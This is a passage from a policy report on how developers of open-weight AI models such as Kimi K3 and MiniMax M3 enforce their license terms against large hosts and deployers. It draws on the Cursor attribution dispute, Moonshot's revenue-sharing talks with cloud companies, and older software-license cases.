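None of this evidence can show that a company runs a safety filter or reports incidents. A filter is normally a separate program, so the weights, the tokenizer and the fingerprint are the same with or without it.

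### Checking how safely a company uses the model

If a fingerprint proved that a bank's chatbot ran on MiniMax M3, MiniMax could ask the bank about the missing label or authorization, but it would still not know whether the bank had tested the chatbot or whether anyone read the complaints.

A developer can partly check a public service by opening an account and sending requests that a filter should block. Refusals alone prove little, because the model may have refused without any filter. The developer can therefore also run the original weights itself and note which harmful requests the model answers. If the host's service regularly blocks those same requests, the host has probably added a safeguard. If the service answers nearly all of them, the host has no effective filter for that kind of request.

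Such a test covers only the requests it includes and the day it is run. A host that recognized the tester's account could also treat it differently. The test is impossible when a company runs the model only for its own staff.

Incident reporting is even harder to check from outside. A host that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may never have looked for any. The developer would need the host's logs and complaint records to tell which, and AWS does not give model developers access to Bedrock's logs.

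The developer therefore needs a contractual right to request information from its customers. Anthropic has one for its closed models on Bedrock. Its terms, which AWS reproduces, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic can also suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy. Moonshot AI's public license for Kimi K3 gives it no right to request information, so Moonshot would have to negotiate one in its separate agreements. Companies that use the model only internally never have to sign those agreements.

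## What has happened when large companies met these terms?

The best-documented dispute over an open-weight license involved Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool. In March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The license for Kimi K2.5 requires large commercial products to display the model's name. The dispute never went to court, and other developers have also relied on public statements, takedown requests and private deals.

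### Cursor's missing label

According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn revealed the connection after using a program to record the requests Cursor sent. One request contained the new model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Fynn's post had 2.6 million views. A Cursor vice president confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake.

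Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. But the label clause also covers "derivative works", so the extra training did not remove the labeling duty.

Cursor's reported revenue was about $167 million a month, over eight times the clause's $20 million limit and enough on its own to trigger the duty. Cursor probably had not passed the limit of 100 million monthly users, although some reports said it had. The investor Tunguz put its daily users at just over one million, and even with many occasional users the monthly total would probably be far below 100 million.

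Moonshot employees objected in public and then deleted their posts. In its official reply, the company said it was proud to see Kimi provide the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a host. Cursor promised to name the base model next time. No payment or penalty was reported.

### Did Cursor break the license?

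Whether Cursor had to display the Kimi K2.5 name depends on Moonshot's contract with Fireworks, which outsiders cannot read. If the contract let Fireworks serve customers without the label, Cursor did not have to display it. If it only let Fireworks host the model, Cursor probably did, because the public license made no exception for a host's customers. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor's use was commercially licensed, but that the product may not originally have met the license's attribution requirements. Both can be true, since permission to use a model does not necessarily include permission to leave out the credit.

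Moonshot's next license, written for Kimi K3 and released four months later, exempts customers of certified partners, so a company in Cursor's position could now leave out the label if its host was certified. Moonshot may have written the exemption with Cursor in mind.

The case gives little reason to think a developer would detect a breach. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked the kind of interception that Fynn used. Fynn thought the missing block was "probably an oversight", and Cursor quickly restored the block. With it in place, an outsider would have needed a harder test, such as comparing token counts. Moonshot may already have known about the arrangement through Fireworks, but its employees' complaints suggest that some of them did not.

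A label can help with safety, because a customer who knows the base model can look up its weaknesses. Tunguz cites a US government evaluation that found Chinese models twelve times more susceptible to attacks that hijack AI agents. That evaluation tested DeepSeek's models, so it doesn't show that Composer 2 had the same weakness. A careful buyer would still want to check, and the license did not require Cursor to check anything itself.

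### What Moonshot asked of the cloud companies

Amazon already hosted a Kimi model before Moonshot asked hosts for money. In February 2026 it added Kimi K2.5 and five other open-weight models to its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) explains that the licenses of earlier Chinese models generally did not require a cloud company to share its revenue. With Kimi K3's license, Moonshot began requiring a separate agreement from large hosts.

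Moonshot's price became public on August 7, when Reuters reported that the company wanted up to 30% of revenue from large commercial users, according to *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. On August 26, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was seeking the same share from the three largest American cloud providers. The talks were at an early stage, and Reuters' sources were not certain that they would lead to agreements.

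The value of a percentage share depends on what it is a share of. Guo Tao, an investor quoted by China Newsweek, said the percentage could apply to everything the customer pays, to the amount left after direct costs, or to a separately calculated charge for the model. If a customer pays $100 and the computing costs $60, a 30% share would be worth $30 on the first basis and $12 on the second. Guo expected 30% to be the upper limit of the negotiation rather than the final rate.

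Moonshot needed cloud providers to reach large businesses, because few customers can afford to run Kimi K3 themselves. The providers had plenty of other models to offer. But they also sell storage, databases and security to customers who come for a model, so hosting Kimi K3 could be profitable even if Moonshot took part of the revenue.

Amazon was the first of the three to reach a reported deal. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on September 21, reported that Kimi K3 was available on Bedrock and that revenue sharing with overseas clouds had begun. Payments depend on how much customers use the model. Alibaba Cloud had reached a similar arrangement. The same day, 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* described this as the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three largest clouds for a share of revenue. That seems premature,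 because the article also said Moonshot was still pursuing deals with several overseas clouds. Amazon's rate does not appear to be public, nor does any signed agreement with Microsoft or Google.

The Amazon deal is the best evidence so far that a threshold clause can change what a very large company does. Amazon hosted Kimi K2.5 under a license that required no share of revenue, and it reportedly pays for Kimi K3. Moonshot did not have to sue, and a lawsuit might have failed because it is unclear whether anyone owns a model's weights.

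Amazon may have cared more about a good relationship with Moonshot than about the risk of a lawsuit. Hosts benefit from a developer's help when they launch a new model. Together AI, a smaller host, announced a partnership with Moonshot in late July that also covers future open-weight models, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. A developer can choose which hosts to help with its next release, and it could use that choice as leverage to ask for safeguards.

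### Did the talks cover safety?

Reuters named three unresolved issues: the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token usage. None is a safety duty, and the reports of the Amazon deal do not mention safety terms either.

The audit is difficult because the company that counts the tokens also pays Moonshot, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out. If Amazon undercounted, by mistake or deliberately, it would pay less. Moonshot therefore needs either access to Amazon's usage records or an auditor both companies trust.

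Access to data would matter more for safety. To learn whether customers were using Kimi K3 to attack computer networks, Moonshot would need to see some of their prompts or receive reports from Amazon. The Next Web expects business customers to ask what a Chinese company can see before they send it anything sensitive. Demanding prompts could therefore drive away the customers whose spending Moonshot wants to share. Amazon could instead send summaries of serious incidents without customers' details, but there is no public sign that the companies discussed this.

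IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), a promotional article from July, says that Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filtering service, would apply to Kimi models automatically and protect against harmful content and prompts designed to manipulate a model. If this works as described, users may be as safe as they would be under a license that required a filter. But the article presents the filter as a feature of Amazon's platform, and nothing in Moonshot's public license would stop Amazon from weakening it.

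### Who was already selling Kimi K3?

Willison found seven hosts selling Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on July 27, a month before the reports of Moonshot's talks with the large clouds. Any host above the license's $20 million limit should have signed an agreement before selling the model. Reuters' sources said some smaller cloud platforms had signed agreements, but didn't name them. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July without disclosing the rate.

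腾讯科技 names several hosts that run the model on their own hardware or offer it through their platforms, but does not say whether they are among the seven hosts Willison mentions.

| Company | Known connection with Moonshot | Has it announced a revenue-sharing agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI | Partnership covering Kimi K3 and later open-weight models | No |
| Modal | Worked with Moonshot to support Kimi K3 on release day | No |
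| DigitalOcean | Checked its service against Moonshot's benchmarks | No |
| Fireworks AI | Authorized partner in the Cursor case | No |
| Baseten and DeepInfra | Offer Kimi K3 | No |
| Chinasoft International | Revenue-sharing agreement | Yes, at an undisclosed rate |

A host with no public record of an agreement may still be complying with the license, because it may have signed privately or earn too little to need an agreement. The hosts' similar prices also do not show that Moonshot controls what they charge. 腾讯科技 found the similarity striking because the hosts have different costs, but it had no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price.

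DigitalOcean's check is the most interesting entry for safety because it shows that a host will test its service against a developer's standard before launch. The check was meant to confirm that the model worked properly, but a developer could add harmful requests to such a test and ask the host to show that its filter blocks them. This would give both sides a clearer standard than the undefined security review in Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3.

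Microsoft's customers could also buy access to Kimi K3 before the reported talks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that the model was available on Microsoft's Foundry service through Fireworks by July 30. Microsoft handled purchasing, identity and billing, while Fireworks ran the model. Microsoft later offered GLM-5.3 in the same way. This arrangement lets a large cloud company sell access to a model while it negotiates with the developer, which weakens the developer's threat to withhold permission.

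NVIDIA opened a trial service for Kimi K3 on August 20. The terms that NVIDIA (2026) published for it include a "Modified MIT License", a description Moonshot had stopped using with Kimi K3. The label may be left over from an earlier Kimi model, but a customer who relied on it could look up the wrong license. NVIDIA's revenue is far above $20 million, and a service that lets outsiders run the model looks like Model as a Service. NVIDIA may have a private agreement with Moonshot.

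### MiniMax and the poor copies

MiniMax changed its license because hosts were damaging its models' reputation. After the Cursor dispute, it released M2.7 under terms that prohibited companies of any size from using the model commercially without written permission. Users who compared these terms with a draft MiniMax had posted about six hours before the release said the draft was milder, and they complained in a long discussion on the model's Hugging Face page.

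A MiniMax employee, Ryan Lee, explained the reason there and on the social network X. Hosts were offering models under MiniMax's name that worked noticeably worse than the originals. Some had compressed the weights too heavily, used the wrong prompt format, or switched to another model without telling customers. People who tried these services blamed MiniMax. Lee also wrote that colleagues had disagreed about whether to publish the weights at all, and that this license was the best result he could get.

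The users wanted the promises in writing. Lee said that personal use was free and that companies would not necessarily have to pay, but the license did not include the second assurance. One user worried about violating the license by earning a single cent. Others pointed out that its list of five banned activities also applied to personal use. MiniMax stopped calling the text a "modified MIT license", which Lee agreed was a poor description.

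MiniMax's later license for M3 comes closer to what he had promised. A company whose products earn less than $20 million a year can use M3 commercially after sending one email. MiniMax may have been responding to the complaints, to the risk of losing small customers to models with simpler terms, or to both.

Several users suggested that MiniMax protect its name instead. It could let anyone host the model but allow only hosts that met a quality standard to call it "MiniMax". One proposal set limits on compression and response time, both of which an outsider can measure. Relying on trademark law would also avoid the argument over who owns the weights. The same approach could work for safety if only hosts that passed a published test of their filters could use the name. However, a host could drop the name and keep the model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

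One commenter treated the Cursor dispute as a precedent for M2.7, arguing that Cursor had to follow Fireworks' terms rather than Moonshot's because Fireworks had its own deal with Moonshot. No court has endorsed that view, but companies may act on it. If they do, a developer that wants a safety duty to apply to deployers will have to require hosts to include it in their customers' contracts.

### Takedown requests and a military use

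Developers have also asked websites to remove material, with mixed results. Meta released the original LLaMA in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, partly to prevent misuse. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. Meta then sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a program that downloaded the leaked files, and GitHub took it down, but copies of the weights kept circulating on file-sharing networks. No judge ruled on whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights, and Meta's target was an individual programmer rather than a large deployer.

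In October 2022, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it but soon withdrew the request. The partners disagreed about who could release the model, and no user had broken a license.

In 2024 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, put pressure on Stability AI by temporarily banning models based on Stable Diffusion 3. Civitai was unsure how much control the license gave Stability AI over modified versions. That July, Stability AI replaced the license with its looser Community License. A distributor can evidently impose its preferences on a developer that needs its audience.

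The clearest public conflict over an acceptable-use clause involved Meta and the Chinese military. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said the army's use of its models was unauthorized. Because the researchers had their own copy of the model, Meta had no account to close and no practical way to make them delete it. Reuters learned of the use from the researchers' own paper, so a military laboratory that published nothing could have escaped notice.

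Within days, Meta made an exception to the same policy and announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A developer can waive its own ban at any time, which is useful when the ban is too broad but also means that other people cannot depend on it to protect them.

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, comes closest to having a system for enforcing an affirmative safety duty. Its license for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an open-weight model released in 2025, requires people who run the model to filter its output or review it manually. According to the model card, the company may contact known deployers at random to verify this, and it sends takedown requests to businesses that misuse its models. But the company does not appear to have published the results of any check or named a large business that changed its safeguards as a result.

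### Counting the cases

Seven episodes have a known dispute or negotiation and a known result.

| Episode | Subject | Route | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Right to release the model | Takedown request | Stability AI withdrew it |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Access to the weights | Takedown request | GitHub removed a download program, but copies of the weights remained |
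| Stable Diffusion 3, 2024 | Money and control of modified versions | Publicity and a distributor's ban | Stability AI loosened its license |
| Llama and the Chinese military, 2024 | Safety | Publicity | Meta condemned the use |
| Cursor, 2026 | Credit | Publicity | Cursor promised to name the base model next time |
| MiniMax M2.7, 2026 | Money and quality | Publicity | MiniMax stopped calling the license "modified MIT" |
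| Kimi K3 on Bedrock, 2026 | Money | Negotiation | Amazon reportedly shares revenue |

Three of the seven cases were mainly about money, two about who could have or publish the weights, one about credit, and one about safety. None went to court. Publicity was the most common route, used in four cases, and in two of them it worked against the developer. Only Cursor's case, about credit, and Amazon's, about money, involved a large company that used a developer's model in its business.

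No public case shows a developer enforcing a safety duty against a large deployer. The Llama case involved safety, but the users were military researchers, who faced no known consequences. Black Forest Labs describes its checks but doesn't report their outcome. Amazon's decision to host GLM-5.3 should have tested Z.ai's security review, but neither company appears to have announced a result.

A lawsuit against Amazon or Microsoft would be hard to hide, and customers would notice if a popular model vanished from Bedrock. The lack of public reports of either is fairly good evidence that developers have not sued over safety or forced a large host to drop a model. Private warnings and filters that a host added during negotiations would not leave this kind of public trace.

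The gap matters most for separate agreements. A safety term that Moonshot and the cloud companies had already settled would not appear in Reuters' list of unresolved issues, and Reuters' sources may not have thought it worth mentioning. Amazon's contract with Moonshot could require incident reports, or it could deal only with payment. The reports indicate only that money was important enough to hold up the talks, and no one has reported the same of safety.

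The companies could settle much of this without revealing prices or customers' data. Moonshot could publish the safety terms it includes in every separate agreement, and Z.ai could list the hosts that have passed its review, with the date and model version for each.

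## What do earlier software licenses show?

Software developers have attached conditions to free code since the 1980s, and the resulting disputes show how large companies respond to these conditions. Courts have enforced duties to publish source code. Vendors have also made large companies pay for software that used to be free, mostly without suing. No court appears to have enforced a license term that forbids harmful uses.

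### Companies that kept their code secret

The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, lets anyone use and change a program free of charge. In return, a company that distributes the program, even inside a device, must offer the source code to whoever receives it. Lawyers call this kind of license *copyleft*. Offering source code is an affirmative duty, as running a safety filter would be, so copyleft lawsuits are the closest precedent for enforcing this kind of duty.

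The German programmer Harald Welte, who helped write the firewall in Linux, founded gpl-violations.org in 2004 to pursue companies that ignored the GPL, Linux's license (Rijo, 2026, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*). That year a Munich court barred Sitecom, which sold wireless routers, from distributing his code until it complied.

The first American lawsuit followed in September 2007. Monsoon Multimedia had shipped a device containing BusyBox, a set of small Linux tools, without offering the source code. According to the open-source news site FOSS Force, the case ended about a month later, after Monsoon agreed to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer and notify customers. The GPL does not require a compliance officer. BusyBox's programmers could ask for one because they owned the copyright and might have persuaded a judge to stop sales of the device. In 2010, a New York judge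 stopped sales by the television maker Westinghouse Digital after it quit defending a similar case.

Two other copyleft plaintiffs wanted to be paid. Artifex, an American company, offers Ghostscript, a program that interprets PDF files, under either a GPL-type license or a paid commercial license. Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, built Ghostscript into its word processor without publishing its own code or paying. When Artifex sued in California in 2016, Hancom argued that it had never agreed to a contract. The judge let the claim proceed, partly because Hancom had said publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL. She later ruled that a jury could base damages on the price of the commercial license, and the companies settled.

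Entr'Ouvert, a small French cooperative, also offered its login software, Lasso, under either the GPL or a paid license. In 2011 it sued the telecom company Orange for using Lasso in a system for a government website. French courts at first rejected the copyright claim and treated the matter purely as a breach of contract, but France's highest court overturned that in 2022. In February 2024, after thirteen years of litigation, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange, which has annual revenue of about €40 billion, to pay damages that included €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm.

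Artifex and Entr'Ouvert both sold the permission that the defendant had failed to get, so each court had a price for it. If a host sold Kimi K3 without signing an agreement, Moonshot AI could likewise point to the share of revenue that other hosts pay. Z.ai could not do this for its security review, which has no price. Artifex and Entr'Ouvert also owned code that people had written by hand, an advantage that a developer suing over weights would probably lack.

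### Can a user enforce the license?

A safety duty protects people other than the developer, so it matters whether those people can sue. *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* may become the first American case to decide whether third parties can sue to enforce a free software license. The Conservancy, a New York nonprofit, bought a Vizio smart television in March 2018 and found that it ran Linux but came without source code.

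PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that Vizio then promised the code and sent six versions during 2019. According to the Conservancy's complaint, none would fully compile, so nobody could turn the code into a working program. The Conservancy answered each version with a detailed report. Vizio stopped replying after January 2020, and the Conservancy sued in October 2021.

The Conservancy sued as a customer, since it does not own the code. It claims to be a *third-party beneficiary*, a person who can enforce a contract between two others because they made it partly for that person's benefit. It argues that Vizio has a contract with Linux's programmers, and that people who buy Vizio's televisions can enforce Vizio's promise to provide source code. Vizio replied that the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, had said that only copyright holders could enforce the license. Bradley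 Kuhn of the Conservancy had once written much the same.

Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court refused to end the case in December 2023. She found no language in the license that excluded claims by third parties. She also observed that copyright holders have no economic incentive to enforce the source-code term, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). Licensors likewise have no economic incentive to enforce safety duties in a model license.

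The case also gives developers some help against preemption, the argument that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim. In 2022 a federal judge, Josephine Staton, sent the lawsuit back to state court. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to *receive* source code, so a promise to supply it is a separate obligation. Copyright law gives nobody a right to a content filter or an incident report either, so a license that required them might survive the same challenge. Z.ai's review clause fits this reasoning less well because it withholds permission to use the model until the host passes. Staton was deciding only which court should hear the case, but Leal later followed her reasoning.

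Vizio won a narrower ruling on whether the license also required it to let owners reinstall modified code on a television and to keep the television working afterward. The Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) granted Vizio's motion because the license does not mention such a duty. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed the television must keep working. A judge who read GLM-5.3's license as literally would require a host to pass Z.ai's review but would not infer a duty to leave the filter on afterward. DLA Piper (2026) cautions that courts elsewhere may be more willing to imply terms.

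In February 2026 Leal left the third-party question for a jury, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. The jury would also consider a simpler claim, based on a menu on Vizio's televisions that offered source code on request. The Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer. The court had already canceled a January trial date, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), and then set a new one for August 10. The Conservancy's case page gave the date only as "late 2026". In mid-November Rijo still described the lawsuit as current, and no verdict appears to be public.

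Even a win for the Conservancy would only partly help victims of an unsafe model. Under California law, someone can enforce other people's contract only if they would benefit from it, the parties made it partly to provide that benefit, and a lawsuit would fit the contract's aims and the parties' expectations. The GPL meets this test well because it promises source code to the people who receive the program.

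A hospital attacked by criminals who used an unfiltered GLM-5.3 service would have a weaker case. It would have to show that Z.ai wrote the review clause to benefit hospitals, but the clause mentions only Z.ai and the host. A child harmed by a chatbot built on MiniMax M3 would have a somewhat better argument, because that license explicitly forbids users to harm minors.

A developer could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the license that gives users or an independent body the right to sue. It could also explicitly rule this out, which its lawyers would probably prefer. Villa (2024) warned in *Vizio lawsuit part 2* that success against Vizio could be a Pyrrhic victory for the GPL. A model whose license let every customer sue would have a similar problem, since a large company could choose another model.

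### How vendors made large companies pay

Docker took five months to change what thousands of companies did, while copyleft lawsuits took years. Docker Desktop is a program that lets developers run software in isolated packages called containers. In August 2021 Docker announced that businesses could keep using it for free only if they had fewer than 250 employees and less than $10 million in annual revenue. Larger businesses had until the end of January 2022 to buy subscriptions, which started at $5 per user per month.

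Docker left companies to work out whether they were over the limit, and the program kept working if they didn't pay. Many paid anyway, and Docker reported early in 2022 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $50 million, about four times the previous year's figure. A company knows how many employees it has, so it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule. It also wanted the security fixes and new versions that Docker kept releasing, and $5 per user was cheap compared with moving every developer to another tool.

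Oracle has been more aggressive with Java, a programming language and the software that runs programs written in it. In 2019 Oracle stopped giving businesses free updates to Java 8, then very widely used. Since January 2023 it has priced new subscriptions by a company's total number of employees. At the list price of $15 per employee per month, a company with 500 employees owes $90,000 a year, even if only ten of them use Java.

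Many Java downloads require an Oracle account, which leaves a record that Oracle can use to find customers who have not paid. Its standard contracts also let it audit a customer's use of its software with 45 days' notice. A company that receives a letter about its Java downloads has to search its computers before it can answer, and it may decide to buy a subscription before any formal audit begins. Other companies have replaced Oracle's Java with free versions built from the same open-source code.

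Both vendors relied on updates to give companies a reason to pay. A company could keep an old copy of Java without paying, but the copy would become less safe each quarter as Oracle fixed flaws in newer versions. Weights do not need this kind of maintenance. A bank that downloaded MiniMax M3 can run the same file for years, and other people make the programs that run it, such as vLLM. The bank might eventually want a better model, but it could get one from any developer.

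The audit right carries over more easily if the company has signed an agreement. Moonshot's reported talks with the American cloud companies covered the auditing of token usage, and a contract with a clause about payment could also include one about safety records. A company that never contacts the developer has granted no such right, and if it gets the weights from a mirror, the developer has no download record like Oracle's.

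In September 2023 Unity, whose engine runs many video games, announced a fee of up to $0.20 each time someone installed a game that had passed certain levels of revenue and installs. The fee would have applied to games already on sale. Unity planned to estimate installs from its own data, which developers could not check. Some studios switched off Unity's advertising service in protest, and others said they would build their next games on a different engine.

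Within two weeks Unity had limited the fee to games made with a future version of the engine, let developers report their own numbers and capped the charge at 2.5% of a game's revenue. It dropped the fee in September 2024 and raised subscription prices instead. A studio could not easily move a finished game off Unity, but it could choose another engine for its next game, and Unity needed that business. AI developers are more exposed to customers leaving in this way, because a company can often replace one model with another far faster than a studio can learn a new engine.

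### Licenses aimed at cloud companies

Cloud companies were selling services based on software that MongoDB, Elastic and Redis gave away, which is the problem Moonshot now has with hosts. MongoDB, a database company, acted first. Until October 2018 it used the Affero GPL (AGPL), a version of the GPL that extends the source-code duty to software people use over a network. It then wrote a stricter license, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires a company that sells the database as a service to publish the code for almost everything it uses to run that service, including its backup, monitoring and hosting software.

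No large cloud company was likely to publish all that, so the SSPL effectively required a separate agreement. Alibaba Cloud signed one with MongoDB in October 2019. Amazon instead launched its own database, DocumentDB, in January 2019. DocumentDB accepted commands written for an older version of MongoDB but did not use MongoDB's software, so the SSPL did not apply to it.

Elastic, the maker of the search engine Elasticsearch, adopted the SSPL and a restrictive license of its own in 2021. Amazon took the last version published under the permissive Apache license and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Redis, another database maker, restricted its license in March 2024. In little more than a week, Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a free successor called Valkey, while Microsoft kept its agreement with Redis. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024 and Redis did the same in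 May 2025, making their software open source again, but by then the substitutes were well established.

There is no known lawsuit against a cloud company for breaking the SSPL. But Elastic sued Amazon in 2019 for using the name "Elasticsearch", and under a 2022 settlement Amazon stopped using the name for its own service. This somewhat supports the MiniMax users who suggested that the company protect its name rather than restrict use of its weights.

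A host that dislikes a model's license can instead offer a comparable model under the MIT license, which takes less work than writing a database. It can also keep serving an older version, as Amazon could with Kimi K2.5, but an old model is harder to improve than old software. Amazon's programmers could add features to the old Elasticsearch code one at a time, whereas bringing Kimi K2.5 up to the level of Kimi K3 would take a great deal of further training and might not work. This strengthens the model developer's position, and may be one reason Amazon reportedly agreed to share revenue with Moonshot even though it had refused to come to terms with MongoDB.

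Neo4j, which makes another kind of database, sued PureThink, a much smaller company that had been its partner. In May 2018, Neo4j released a version of its software under the text of the AGPL plus the Commons Clause, which barred people who had not paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services. The AGPL says that someone who receives a program with a "further restriction" may remove that restriction. PureThink's John Mark Suhy relied on this term when he promoted a version without the Commons Clause and called it free and open source.

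The trial judge held that the AGPL stops licensees from adding restrictions but leaves the original licensor free to do so (quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*). Suhy therefore had no right to remove the clause, and his description of the software was false advertising (Open Source Initiative, *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*). An appeals court agreed in 2022 that the description was false, in a non-precedential decision. In 2024 the trial judge ordered the defendants to pay about $597,000.

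Suhy appealed, and two nonprofits filed briefs on the disputed clause. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that users may remove further restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation (2025), which wrote the AGPL, told the court that Neo4j had misstated the foundation's position.

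A host could not use Suhy's argument against Moonshot or Z.ai, because both built their licenses on the MIT text, which contains no right to remove added terms. *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2026) describes the AGPL clause that grants this right as a defense against programs that carry advertising their users cannot remove. A large company that must show "Kimi K3" on its screens does not have that defense.

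The false advertising claim might also work for weights, because it does not require a copyright. If a host removed MiniMax M3's license file and told customers that the model was open source, MiniMax could claim that a competitor was misleading them. The host would probably answer that nobody owns the weights and that its description was therefore true. Even a successful claim would change only what the host told customers and would not make the service safer.

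### Licenses that forbid harm

The oldest well-known ethical clause in a software license dates from 2002, when the programmer Douglas Crockford added "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to the MIT license for his JSON software, which handles a common format for exchanging data. The clause was a joke, but lawyers had to take it seriously. Crockford later told audiences that IBM had asked for an exception, and that he had given the company, its customers, partners and "minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil.

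Crockford does not appear to have sued anyone over the clause. Its main effect was to drive away careful users who meant no harm, because nobody could say what it prohibited or be sure of complying. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including software under the JSON license, and the Linux distribution Debian treats the license as non-free.

Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, released in September 2019, defines harm more carefully by referring to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The third version, from 2021, requires the company to accept a duty of care toward people its business might harm, and gives those people a right to sue. The Conservancy has spent five years trying to establish this kind of third-party enforcement for the GPL. But no one appears to have used the right to sue under the Hippocratic License. Few popular projects adopted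 the license, and a company that expects trouble under it can choose different software.

The ethical dispute with the largest practical effect did not involve a license term. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, which makes software for managing servers, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Vargo had once worked for Chef, and its customers still used code he had written and published. He removed the code from the public sites that hosted it, and some customers' systems stopped working.

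Chef restored the code within hours, as its open-source license allowed. The company at first defended the contract, but its own employees objected too, and four days after Vargo's protest it announced it would not renew its agreements with ICE or the US border agency. A lawsuit would have failed, because Chef had done nothing the license prohibited.

### When enforcement worked

Across these cases, enforcement has usually followed money, a clear breach and continuing dependence on the vendor. The pattern has exceptions.

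| Case | Could the enforcer gain money? | Was there a clear breach? | Did the other side still need the vendor? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifex v. Hancom | Yes | Yes: no code and no payment | No | Settlement |
| Entr'Ouvert v. Orange | Yes | Yes, but the courts took years to agree on the type of claim | No | Damages |
| Conservancy v. Vizio | No: it wants the code | Yes, if the code would not compile | No | No known verdict |
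| Docker Desktop | Yes | Yes: employees and revenue | Yes, for updates | Many companies paid |
| Oracle's Java | Yes | Usually, once Oracle had download records | Yes, for security fixes | Some paid, others switched |
| Unity's fee | Yes | No: Unity would have estimated the installs | Yes, for existing games | Unity withdrew the fee |
| MongoDB, Elastic and Redis | Yes | No: Amazon used substitutes | Not Amazon | Elastic and Redis restored an open-source option |
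| Neo4j v. PureThink | Yes | Disputed | No | Damages, then an appeal |
| JSON and Hippocratic licenses | No | No known breach | No | No known enforcement |
| Chef and ICE | No | No | Yes, until Chef restored the code | Chef agreed not to renew the contract |

A financial stake is the least consistent part of the pattern. Welte and the Conservancy went to court because they believed in free software, and Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have difficulty proving any financial harm. A court could still order Vizio to hand over the code. A nonprofit that cared about AI safety might be just as persistent, but it would need a license that let it sue, and the published licenses for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3 do not give it that right.

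In nearly every success, it mattered that the breach was clear. The Conservancy could test Vizio's code six times by trying to compile it, and Docker's customers could check the employee limit by counting their staff. The clauses on money and attribution in model licenses are nearly as clear, but Z.ai's security review and MiniMax's ban on allowing harmful uses are much less clear.

Customers' dependence on a software owner seems to have worked mainly as a substitute for going to court. Hancom and Orange had all the code they needed, so the owners had to sue. Docker and Oracle could usually rely on customers wanting the next update. A model developer has trouble with both lawsuits and dependence, because its copyright in the weights is doubtful and the weights keep working without its support. It has some influence over hosts that want its help with the next model, but almost none over a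 company that is content with the one it already has. Chef's customers lost service because their systems were still fetching Vargo's code from a public site, but a bank that keeps a copy of M3 on its own machines doesn't need to download it again.

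## How does public law strengthen or undercut the terms?

A government can inspect a company and fine it, which neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai can do. Public law could therefore supply much of the enforcement that license terms lack. So far, most AI safety law regulates the companies that train models, and few rules apply to large companies that only use them. European law even discourages developers from writing terms for large companies, because such terms can bring the developer extra duties.

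### What a threshold clause costs a developer in Europe

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A developer that puts one on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
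- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from three of these duties, but Cooley notes that it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

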